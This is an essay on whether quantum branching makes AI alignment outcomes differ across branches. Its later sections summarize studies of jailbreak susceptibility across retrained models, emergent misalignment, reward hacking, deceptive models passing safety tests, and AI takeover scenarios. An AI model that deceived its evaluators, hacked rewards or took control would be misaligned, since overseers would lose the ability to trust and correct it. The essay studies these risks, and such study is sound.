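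AI weather models are also a poor guide to that speed. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that these models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time amplified small disturbances slowly and stayed skillful for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version amplified them much faster and stayed skillful for only two days. The real atmosphere contains those small motions, so its branches should separate within the two or three weeks that physics-based models predict.

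### From noisy cells to different people

Once the weather differs, people take different routes, cancel different plans and have different accidents. Noise inside their bodies also makes a difference. A participant in an online discussion about many-worlds guessed that molecular noise in one brain would have effects other people could notice within weeks and would change some important decisions within years. But a commenter elsewhere compared the brain to a radiation-resistant chip that has three copies of each circuit and uses the majority result, so a stray particle has to upset two copies at once to change the outcome. If groups of neurons pool their signals in a similar way, someone with a strong reason to accept a job will accept it in nearly every branch, though they may answer the phone a second earlier in some.

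A one-second difference in timing is more than enough to change who is conceived. Tens or hundreds of millions of sperm usually compete for an egg, and practically every one carries different DNA. A man passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, which allows about 8.4 million combinations. Before that, the paired chromosomes exchange segments (recombination), which makes the number vastly larger. A slight change in timing, or in the motion of the fluid the sperm swim through, can let a different sperm reach the egg first. The resulting child is a different person, and about half the time differs in sex from the child born in the other branch.

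Recombination is sensitive to noise because single molecular machines make the cuts and exchanges. The resulting differences between branches appear sooner in sperm than in eggs. Sperm take two to three months to develop, so within a few months of a split, men in separate branches are producing sperm with DNA that exists in only one branch. In women, recombination begins before birth, so branches that split today will have the same recombined eggs for a generation, although a couple may conceive in a different month and so from a different egg.

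Two or three weeks after two branches split, the weather differs everywhere and hardly anyone's day has the same timing to the second in both, so nearly every conception should produce a different child. The first of these children are born about nine months later, and roughly 130 million more are born every year. Half the people in the world are now younger than about 31, so close to half of each branch's population would be people who don't exist in the other after three decades, and almost everyone would be after a century.

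People who were alive when the branches divided are the same people in each branch, however differently their lives go, so all of today's AI researchers exist in every branch that starts today. Branches that divided in 1900 would almost certainly share none of them, although different researchers might still have built much the same AI.

### Whether differences spread or get rounded away

The online discussion began with a proposal to "split the timeline" by making important choices with a quantum measurement, so that branches would be less likely to share the same fate. The proposer doubted that ordinary quantum noise would be enough to do this. In their view, a slightly worse exam result in childhood "gets rounded down to 0" because it changes no decision. They also thought that some kinds of extinction, including extinction by misaligned AI, might be attractors, meaning states that many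 different starting points lead to. By analogy, small accidents could conceivably have prevented the industrial revolution, but it would be strange if they had.

Another participant thought this picture of the world was much too stable. If someone had painted a house a different color 1,000 years ago, their best guess about today's weather in a given place would be the historical average there. They also imagined idealized particles bouncing around in a box. If one particle's direction changed very slightly, all the others would eventually be in an arrangement unrelated to the one they would have had. The participant thought that anyone who believes human history behaves differently is making a strong empirical claim.

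The weather research supports the second participant about details. But the first may still be right about extinction, because branches can differ in every detail and still have the same broad outcome. After the change to one particle, every particle in the box ends up somewhere else, but the pressure on the walls stays the same. Two branches that divided a year ago will have rain on different days, but London will be colder in January than in July in both. Similarly, different people in different jobs might make the same discoveries and the same mistakes.

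Coarse outcomes are often stable because many small, independent effects cancel. Suppose 100 million people vote, and quantum noise gives each an independent 51% chance of choosing the first of two candidates. No two branches would have the same list of who voted for whom, but the second candidate would win in fewer than one branch in 10<sup>8,000</sup>.

The noise matters far more when one small event affects many people at once. One commenter on *will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election* suggested it could do so through a candidate's health, since everyone has precancerous cells and a chance event could turn one into a tumor. Another pointed out that in 1976 Jimmy Carter won Ohio by only about 11,000 votes and Wisconsin by about 35,000. Losing both states would have cost Carter the presidency, and bad weather on election day might shift that many votes. A conception can also have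 large effects if the child grows up to lead a country or found a company.

Small chances of this sort are large by the standards of the bargain. A commenter on a related post supposed that an election has a 10% chance of depending on some event, such as the weather, and that the event is 1% quantum-random, which makes the result 0.1% random. If quantum noise sent even 0.1% of branches to a successful outcome for AI, that would be 1,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold that applies when survivors pay 1% and sparing humanity means a year's delay. An attractor would have to be extraordinarily strong to push the share of successful branches below that threshold. Even if most accidents come to nothing, enough branches could still succeed.

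The divergence of the branches also doesn't guarantee that enough of them could pay. Noise spreads them across the futures that are possible from a given starting point. If nearly all of those futures contain a civilization that cannot align its AI, few branches will be able to pay, even if they differ in their weather and in which children are born.

The times below are measured from the moment two branches split. The last four rows are inferences from the timing of human reproduction and the world's current age structure.

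| Time since the branches divided | What differs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About a billionth of a second | Positions of individual air molecules | Albrecht and Phillips's collision formula |
| 2 seconds | Eddies 10 centimeters across | Bandak and colleagues' simplified turbulence model |
| 17 minutes | Eddies 1 kilometer across | The same model |
| Up to 3 days | Weather systems smaller than 200 kilometers | Zhang and colleagues' forecasts |
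| Up to 10 days | Weather systems smaller than 1,000 kilometers | The same forecasts |
| 2 to 3 weeks | Weather across whole continents | Zhang and colleagues; Judt |
| A few weeks | Which child nearly every new pregnancy will produce | Sensitivity of conception to timing |
| 9 to 10 months | Nearly all newborn babies | Length of pregnancy |
| 30 years | Close to half of the people alive | Present age structure |
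| 100 years | Almost everyone alive | Human lifespan |

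## Whether AI development could have taken another course

Replacing everyone on Earth would not raise q, the share of branches in which alignment succeeds, if the new people made the same mistakes.

An outcome is contingent if history could easily have gone another way, and inevitable if it would have happened in nearly every alternative history. Philosophers of science often use narrower definitions. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* follows the philosopher Ian Hacking in defining contingentism as the claim that a field of science could have developed differently and been just as successful, yet incompatible with ours in some non-trivial way. Inevitabilism is the denial of that claim. The bargain depends on a much weaker claim than Hacking's contingentism. Scientists in two branches could discover all the same laws of physics even if the branches differ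 in which company builds the first AI able to take over the world, and in how careful that company is.

The philosopher John Beatty distinguishes two meanings of contingency. An outcome may be unpredictable, because the same starting point can lead to several results, or it may depend on a particular earlier event. The share of branches that reach an outcome measures only the first kind of contingency.

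For AI, we can ask separately whether anyone builds transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did), when they build it, and under what institutions and with what methods. A branch that never builds it contains no paperclip maximizer, but also nobody rich enough to pay one in another branch. The date matters if people would use extra time to prepare. Institutions and methods matter most directly, since a careful developer may succeed at alignment where a hasty one fails, provided that alignment is possible at all.

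### Whether someone else would have done it

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers found sunspots in 1611. Adams and Le Verrier both predicted Neptune in 1845, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that such cases suggest a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. He noted that writers had independently arrived at this same idea many times over the centuries.

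Discoveries that only one person made are weak evidence against the idea, because nobody has reason to reinvent something that is already widely known. Merton even proposed, in an earlier paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples".

But Merton also attached conditions that people tend to leave out when they cite him for inevitability. Historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton thought that a genius does the work of a considerable number of less talented scientists. On that view, Newton's discoveries would have been made without him, but they would have taken many people and perhaps much longer. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes both Mendel's results on heredity, dated 1865, and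 their rediscovery by three botanists in 1900, so if the discoveries on it were inevitable, an inevitable discovery can still be delayed by 35 years.

A list of coincidences also can't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology found that 2.9% of protein structures had been worked out independently by more than one team. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first suggest a far lower rate, about 0.02% of patents.

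If a scientist abandons an idea and there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is still 54–67%. Clancy thinks most research is like this, but the most promising ideas attract many more people. The most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being published each year, the chance that it remains undiscovered for 20 years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that the main body of scientific and technical knowledge has a lot of redundancy but the details do not, and that the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance people recognize only in hindsight.

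Wars that cut scientists off from each other show roughly how science might develop in separate histories. After the First World War began, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the topics that the two sides studied grew less similar each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialties. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Both countries still built hydrogen bombs and space rockets, though espionage meant that their efforts were not fully independent.

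*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) claims broader support for Merton from more than 40 million journal articles. It counts papers as multiple discoveries when each independently displaces the same older paper, so that later authors cite the new paper instead of the old one. This standard is loose because two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same idea. The study relies on a citation measure called the disruption index, and *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that even a perfect score may reflect only a change in what people cite. The older, smaller counts seem safer to use.

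Simultaneous discoveries show what people are likely to find next, given the knowledge and tools they already have, but not that people were bound to have that knowledge and those tools. Newton and Leibniz had inherited much of the same mathematics, and Bell and Gray worked in the same country with the same telegraph equipment. Such discoveries are therefore much better evidence about branches that divided a few years ago than about branches that divided two centuries ago.

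### Leaders who died and leaders who survived

Removing some people at random would test whether individuals change history, and assassination attempts come close to that experiment. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) collected 298 publicly reported attempts on national leaders' lives between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died.

People tend to attack leaders in times of crisis, so comparing countries with and without assassination attempts would be misleading. Jones and Olken instead compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, reasoning that luck mostly decides the result once the attacker has used the weapon. In 1976, a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed several bystanders. In 1939, bad weather kept Hitler from flying home from Munich, so he left a beer hall early to catch a train and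 missed a bomb by 13 minutes. Weather differs between branches that separated a few weeks earlier. To check their method, Jones and Olken compared eight characteristics of the countries and leaders before the attacks and found a significant difference only in population.

When an autocrat died in an attack, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year than when the autocrat survived. Ten years later, it was 19 points more likely to be a democracy. That gap had largely disappeared after 20 years, although leaders who left office between 11 and 20 years after the attack were still 21 points more likely to have been replaced lawfully. The death of a democratic leader made no difference to institutions. The outcome of an attack did not affect whether a new war began, but moderate conflicts already in progress were 33 points more likely to intensify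 if the leader died.

Attackers killed the leader in a little under a quarter of the serious attempts. If quantum noise settles the result at that rate, and a death raises the chance of democracy by 13 points, then roughly 3% of the branches that divide shortly before an attack on an autocrat will become democracies because the leader died. Jones and Olken found some evidence that failed attacks slightly lower the chance of democracy, so attacks as a whole may hardly change the average level of democracy. But q depends more on how much branches differ than on the average, and 3% is 30,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold calculated earlier.

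A change of government is still far from a solution to alignment. Jones and Olken studied heads of state, and a technology that many organizations pursue in several countries is harder to redirect than one government. Their contrast between autocracies and democracies may still apply to AI development, because one person's absence seems to matter most where few rules constrain that person. A founder who controls a company's votes is somewhat like an autocrat, while a chief executive whose staff and investors can all leave is closer to an elected president.

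### Replaying songs and bacteria

The essay *Progression of the Inevitable* mentions 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but concedes that convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history and getting the same result. Biologists have argued about such a rerun for decades. Stephen Jay Gould thought that replaying "the tape of life" with even a minute change would lead to a very different outcome. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) contrasts his view with that of Simon Conway Morris, who believed that evolution keeps arriving at similar solutions. Nobody can rerun the history of AI, but researchers have rerun a few simpler processes.

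In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 pop songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without seeing other people's choices. In each of two runs, the software randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

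The worlds ended up with different hits. One song that ranked 26th among people choosing independently came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most of the others could finish almost anywhere. AI companies also benefit from early success, because having customers, investors or researchers helps a company attract the others. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that a different company would lead the field in many branches, though this would help humanity only if that company were a better leader. But every world had the same 48 songs and a market for them, so the experiment has no bearing on whether anyone builds AI.

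The most famous biological replay began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Blount, Lenski and Losos review the results in *Contingency and Determinism in Evolution* (2018). All 12 populations became much better at growing on glucose, their cells got larger, and many of the same genes mutated. Only one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen was present. This took more than 30,000 generations, although every flask had contained citrate from the start. Lenski's group then revived frozen samples from earlier stages of that population and let them evolve again. The ability occasionally reappeared, but only in descendants of bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier mutation had apparently made the final step possible.

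So populations under the same pressure improved in similar ways, while a rare innovation depended on what had happened before. AI developers are all under pressure to build more capable systems, so one might expect the same improvements in most branches. A safety technique, or an institution able to require it, could be more like the citrate mutation. But the comparison fails on timing, because replays started from later generations of the bacteria were more likely to produce the mutation, whereas Soares believes a civilization's prospects get worse as it passes points of no return.

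Neither experiment had nearly enough runs to show whether a chance is above or below something like one in a million, which is what survivors considering the bargain would want to know about q. If no population had evolved to use citrate, the true chance per population could still have been as high as 22%, at 95% confidence, or as low as one in a trillion. Historical evidence can show that people and accidents make a difference, but it can't measure shares as small as one in a million.

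### Turning points in AI

AI researchers have also made some discoveries more than once. Between about 1970 and 1986, several researchers independently worked out backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how to adjust the connections in a neural network to reduce its errors. In 2012, three researchers in Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on two graphics processors, and their success set off the current boom. A group in Switzerland had already won smaller contests in 2011 with a similar approach. Neural networks had been a minority interest for years, which made them the kind of idea that Clancy considers fragile, but by 2012 another group would probably have had a similar success soon if the Toronto researchers had not.

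Cheaper computing had made both efforts possible. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the computing power available per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a calculation that costs $16 million today will cost $1 million in ten years. Dozens of companies will be able to afford a project that only one can afford now, and each will have reason to fear that a competitor will finish first. An accident that stops one developer does little to slow the fall in prices or reduce the competition among the others. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would set back every developer, but the remaining chip manufacturers would still have a strong incentive to rebuild.

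Which companies lead the field depended much more on chance. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015, partly because he worried about Google's lead. In 2021, senior people who had left OpenAI over its direction founded Anthropic. A few friendships and quarrels connect these companies, and if one of those relationships had gone differently, the next company might have had other founders or never existed.

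OpenAI's leadership later came close to changing altogether. On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The removal would have failed if any one of them had voted against it. One of the four, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, publicly regretted the decision three days later. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return. In the meantime, the board asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about merging the two companies, and he declined.

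One can easily imagine branches in which Altman never left OpenAI, or never returned, or in which Amodei ended up running both OpenAI and Anthropic. Control of a leading laboratory can clearly depend on a few people over a few days. The technology it builds may depend less on such events, since most of OpenAI's staff would apparently have continued the same work at Microsoft if the board had held firm.

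In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Other managers might have released it anyway. But a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so the decision probably changed which model the public received more than the pace of AI development.

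Together with the falling cost of computing, these cases suggest that only a catastrophe or an unusually firm political decision would now prevent transformative AI from being built. The date seems less fixed, and could shift by months if one company changes its plans and perhaps by years if the supply of chips fails. Which institutions are in charge is the least settled, and a change there could most plausibly affect alignment.

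### Counting from 5, 50 or 200 years ago

Soares thinks humanity's doom is closely tied to its recorded history, and that a civilization that would handle AI well may be found only among branches that separated from ours long ago. He says he has no idea how much quantum luck it would have taken in the 1880s to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science and influenced the culture in just the right way. He suspects that the points of no return come weeks, months or perhaps years before the end. He rules out decades, because over that time quantum noise can replace much of the population.

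Matolcsi thinks that wars, chip shortages and policy accidents could still change the course of AI development in the last few years. He also argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the payers don't have to come from branches that split now. They only have to be similar enough to us that his proposal is evidence of what they would do.

Both could be right. The share of branches that succeed from an earlier moment is the average of the shares from all the presents it led to, weighted by their measure. Suppose that only one in a trillion branches succeeds from our present, but that one in a thousand of the branches from 1826 led to a present from which half succeed. The share from 1826 is then about one in 2,000, even though the share from our present is far smaller.

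Over the next five years, nearly all the adults who matter to AI development will be the same people in every branch, with the same factories, companies and ideas. The record of simultaneous discovery applies best to this period, and it suggests that they will build similar systems. Leadership can still vary between branches. Matolcsi put the chance that any given important person dies, becomes seriously ill or loses their career to a scandal at no less than 0.1% a year. If one such accident in a thousand turned failure into success, that alone would bring q to one in a million. But a new chief executive would not be enough if alignment requires 30 more years of research. The historical evidence makes such accidents plausible, but gives almost no indication of how often they would turn failure into success.

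Ryan Greenblatt tried to set a lower bound on the share of branches for a slightly longer period. He assumed that if Soares had never existed, the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by one in ten billion. Over ten years, a little quantum noise could give Soares an extra week of work, for instance by changing whether he gets sick. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so it should prevent a takeover in about one branch in ten trillion.

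That is around four billion times larger than 2<sup>−75</sup>, but 100,000 times too small to compensate an AI for a year's delay by Matolcsi's upper estimate of the AI's loss, even if the survivors gave it everything they had. Greenblatt also pointed out that the supposed value of Soares's work is an average over facts that nobody yet knows, some of which would make the work useless. For example, if alignment is far out of reach, the extra week saves nobody in any branch.

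In a typical branch that split from ours in December 1976, about three-quarters of the people now alive would not exist. Hassabis, who was born that July, would exist, but Altman and Amodei would not. Microprocessors were already on sale, and at Clancy's illustrative rate of 10% a year, an important discovery has only about a 0.5% chance of going unmade for 50 years. Most of these branches would probably build transformative AI eventually, though the date could easily differ by a decade or more, and the leading companies would have different names and rules. Soares agreed that setting 75 quantum bits 50 years ago would very likely be enough to rescue humanity, since "75 bits is a lot of population rerolls." That concedes less than it might seem, because if only one in 2<sup>75</sup> branches survived, they could pay for at most a single star. The assassination study gives a better reason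 to expect a much larger share. Chance events can alter a country's institutions for at least a decade, and a great many of them happen in 50 years. q from 1976 could be below one in a million only if almost none of the resulting differences in government and culture could make success possible.

Branches that split in 1826 share their geography, human biology, the early stages of industrialization and whatever people had learned by then. The multiple discoveries and the assassinations are not much of a guide to such a long period, because the co-discoverers shared recent history and Jones and Olken followed their countries for 20 years at most. Institutional differences have ten times as long to build on one another here, and some of these branches may have different great powers, different ideologies or no world wars. A share below one in a million would then mean that hardly any of these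 civilizations could align its AI. Human nature could be part of the reason, since people everywhere compete and take risks. The other likely reason is that alignment is too hard for any civilization at that stage, whatever happened in the last two centuries.

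## How far alignment depends on facts common to every branch

Mathematics is the same in every branch, even where companies, laws and people differ. Training an AI is a calculation, so if every step is identical, including the order in which the processors add numbers, the result is as fixed as a digit of pi. In practice, processors vary slightly, so people in another branch could make exactly the same choices and still get a somewhat different model. But a method that usually works in one branch will usually work in the others too. However, companies train AI on human writing, which differs between branches that separated long ago.

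In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares considers two hypotheses about facts common to every branch, either that a civilization can "just bumble its way into AI alignment" or that ours is "nowhere near up to this task". Someone who can't tell which is true might put the chance of success at 50%, even though almost every branch that starts today would succeed if the first is true and fail if the second is.

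### What no branch can change

Developers can train a model in only a limited range of situations, and they hope it will behave well in others. How a given training method tends to generalize is the same in every branch. Training a model to be honest in conversation might also make it honest when it runs a company, or it might teach the model to be honest only when someone might check. Whichever it does, the result will tend to be the same for everyone who uses the method.

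The share of branches that succeed also depends on whether deception is easy to detect. Suppose one training run in 100 produces an aligned model and nobody can influence which one. Developers with a reliable test for deception can discard the failures and try again, and 300 attempts give them a 95% chance of at least one success. Without such a test, they release the first model that seems well behaved, and only about 1% of branches succeed. An unreliable test could do further harm by favoring models that are good at passing it.

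Alignment also depends on how far the methods people find easily are from methods that work. Past simultaneous discoveries suggest that branches which divided recently will find the same obvious methods at about the same time. Nearly all of these branches will succeed if those methods work, but if it takes decades more to find methods that do, nearly all of them will build a superintelligence with ones that don't.

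### Difficulty, competence and luck

We can measure such facts, human effort, and accidents in the same unit, years of safety research. Difficulty is the amount of research that alignment requires. Competence is the amount a civilization usually completes before someone builds an AI able to take over. It depends on how many people work on the problem, how good they are, and how long companies and governments are willing to wait. Luck is the amount that accidents add or take away in a particular branch. Alignment succeeds if competence plus luck equals or exceeds difficulty.

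Suppose our civilization usually completes ten years' worth of research, and that luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The share of successful branches then depends on the difficulty as follows.

| Research that alignment requires | Share of branches that succeed |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 99.4% |
| 8 years | 84% |
| 10 years | 50% |
| 12 years | 16% |
| 14 years | 2.3% |
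| 20 years | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 30 years | 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> |

Luck has a large effect only if the research alignment requires is within a few years of what the civilization can complete. Almost no accident could cause failure if alignment takes five years of research, or prevent it if alignment takes 30. In between, the outcome can depend on the civilization's competence. If alignment takes 20 years, a civilization that usually completes 25 succeeds in 99.4% of its branches, while ours almost always fails. Soares expects something like this in many of the cases where humanity dies. His example of a civilization capable of solving alignment is dath ilan, a much better coordinated version of Earth in Eliezer Yudkowsky's fiction.

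In these terms, someone could put the chance of success at 20% because they are certain that the difficulty is 11.7 years, or because they think there is a 20% chance that it is five years and an 80% chance that it is 30.

Where competence ends and luck begins depends on the starting moment. The quality of our institutions is part of competence for branches that divide today, but much of it is luck for branches that divided in 1826. The difficulty of alignment is the same whichever starting moment one chooses.

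The very small shares in the table depend on the bell curve, which makes large accidents extremely rare. If its standard deviation were four years instead of two, the share at a difficulty of 20 years would rise from one in 3.5 million to 0.6%. Real accidents may not follow a bell curve. If a war in one branch out of 1,000 stopped AI development long enough for 30 more years of safety research, about one branch in 1,000 would succeed even at a difficulty of 30 years, far above the one-in-a-million threshold calculated earlier.

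Soares has a rule of thumb that gives much lower numbers. If a population comes nowhere near solving alignment, he thinks rescuing it would take roughly as many bits of quantum luck as it would take to specify an aligned AI, given what those people already know. Seventy-five bits is less information than ten typed characters. If people lacked an insight that takes even one paragraph to write down, the chance of finding it at random would be far below 2<sup>−75</sup>.

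But people usually find ideas by working them out rather than by typing at random, and more time can help them do that. A one-in-1,000 accident that provides the time requires only about ten bits of luck. Soares's rule is more convincing if the same people would spend the extra time pursuing the same bad ideas.

### Training the same model twice

Researchers can observe one small kind of luck directly by retraining a model with a different random seed, the number from which software generates the other "random" numbers it needs. Those numbers determine, for example, the model's initial settings and the order of its training examples. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so if a programmer types 42, every branch that divides afterwards gets identical numbers. The seed differs between branches only if something physical feeds into it, such as the time on the computer's clock, electrical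 noise in a chip, or a person who happens to pick another number.

Physical differences can also enter later. A graphics processor does many additions at once, and slight variations in timing can change the order in which it combines the results. Because computers round intermediate results, a different order can change the last digit. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that even extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect shrinks rapidly as training proceeds.

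The resulting models can behave differently in ways that matter for safety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used models with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Other researchers had already pretrained three of these models on each of 25 datasets, changing only the seed between the three. Pretraining is the long first stage of learning from text. Chang and colleagues then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They tested these on more than 3,000 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to answer a harmful request, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each one.

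Two models' failure rates across the prompts had a correlation of 0.984 when the models came from the same pretraining run, and 0.811 when they came from different runs on the same data. Changing the data as well lowered the correlation only a little further, to 0.779.

The researchers also repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using its original seed. The two repeats differed only in the uncontrolled behavior of the processors, yet models built on them had a correlation of 0.851. That is much closer to the 0.814 for models with different seeds and the same data than to the correlation between models from a single run. If timing variations come from quantum noise, branches that divide before a long pretraining run will probably get noticeably different models from it, even with the same code, data and seed. Branches that divide after pretraining will get models with nearly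 the same weaknesses.

However, a lucky run changed which attacks succeeded much more than it changed how safe the model was overall. The models failed to refuse 53% of the time on average, according to automatic scoring that missed some refusals. A single model typically differed by 3.4 percentage points from the average for models with the same data. The choice of data and the differences between runs each accounted for about half the variation in overall failure rates, though these proportions are quite uncertain. The strongest attacks tended to work on every model.

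*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a new purpose. For each combination of model and data, the researchers trained five copies that differed only in their seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, and the seed affected only how much. The widest range of harmfulness scores across five copies was 0.73 to 0.82.

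Luck looks more important in experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 openly available models to write insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds and three with only one, so at face value the seed decided the outcome for a quarter of the models.

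But that count depends on a cutoff for statistical significance. One of the three, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 0.99 points worse on a ten-point scale with the first seed and 2.06 points worse with the second, but only the second result counted as misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, so changing the data removed most of the apparent role of luck.

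The choice of method can also matter more than the random seed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied models that had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how their training tasks are scored. It compared models trained on synthetic documents with models given instructions in their prompts, using four or five separate runs for each method. Every run in one group scored higher for misalignment than every run in the other, which is the clearest statistical difference so few runs can show. Leaving out one of the tests made the result somewhat less clear.

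*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. It also predicted a model's detailed alignment scores from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning began. At least in these experiments, much of the result seems to have been present in the model and the data from the start.

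### How well alignment training carries over

The data and the starting model usually affect the outcome of harmful training more than the seed does. But the bargain depends more on whether beneficial training is equally dependable and whether people will find the right kind.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older version of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and the reasons behind them also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on the test but not in separate audits.

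Most developers would first try training on the kind of case that a model gets wrong, and if they looked only at the test score, they would think it had worked. In branches where nobody runs the additional audits, developers could easily stop there, even though the better method would have worked for them too.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early can be a simple precaution against emergent misalignment. Their models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while preserving at least 90% of the skill. A careful developer in any branch could do this. Early stopping was less useful for medical advice, where misalignment appeared too early for developers to avoid it and still keep 90% of the skill. So even competent developers may find the precaution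 nearly sufficient for one problem and inadequate for another.

Jack Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic on understanding how its models work internally, is less encouraging. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His assessment is compatible with the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, since some methods can generalize well even if most don't. Together they make it hard to believe that every reasonable attempt at alignment will succeed, but they are also some evidence against the view that present methods achieve nothing beyond the situations they cover.

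### From today's models to a superintelligence

All of this is weak evidence about how often a superintelligence would turn out aligned, partly because small models may be misleading. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment grew with model size and appeared consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues repeated all of pretraining, but their largest models were 200 times smaller than that. Repeated runs of larger models could vary more or less than theirs did.

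The experiments also measure how often a model gives bad answers, whereas a takeover could depend on a single decision. A three-point difference in failure rate matters little if developers can correct the failures, but it could be decisive if one bad choice gives an AI permanent control. A superintelligence might also reconsider its own goals, and nobody knows whether that would erase or magnify small differences left by training.

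The share of branches that succeed also depends heavily on how many systems have to be aligned by luck. Suppose again that one training run in 100 is aligned by chance. If the first system capable of taking control settles the future, about 1% of branches succeed, which is more than enough for the bargain. But if ten successive systems all have to be aligned, each independently by chance, the share falls to one in 10<sup>20</sup>. An aligned first system might help align the second, and the share would then be much higher because the later successes would no longer be independent.

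Like the replays of bacteria, these experiments also have far too few runs to measure very small shares.

### Estimates for the unfavorable cases

Without direct evidence, a few participants have guessed how many civilizations would succeed if alignment turned out to be hard. Ryan Greenblatt gave the clearest figures in the comments on Matolcsi's essay. He put the chance of an AI takeover in our universe at 35%. He thought that in the worst tenth of cases, 30% of civilizations in a similar state of knowledge would still avoid one. He added that he hadn't thought about these numbers very carefully.

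By his figures, the chance of takeover is 70% in the worst tenth of cases and averages about 31% in the rest. The facts about alignment therefore matter, but competence and luck matter a lot too, because if the facts alone determined the outcome, every civilization in the worst tenth would fail.

Greenblatt understood Soares to put the chance of AI takeover at about 85%. He argued that even someone that pessimistic should expect more than 0.1% of comparable civilizations to keep control when the facts common to all of them are unfavorable. Soares replied that there was a decent chance the civilizations' failures were "hypercorrelated".

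Soares's own guesses apply to the case where our civilization has failed. He doubted that anything like 1% of humanity's branches from the last 12,000 years would survive. For branches closer to ours, he thought even one in a billion seemed too high, though he considered our overall odds of success much better.

| Estimate | Overall chance of success | Share that succeeds in unfavorable cases | What the share covers |
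|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own | 65% | 30% in the worst tenth of cases | Civilizations in a similar state of knowledge |
| Greenblatt, starting from Soares's pessimism | About 15% | More than 0.1% in the worst tenth of cases | Civilizations in a similar state of knowledge |
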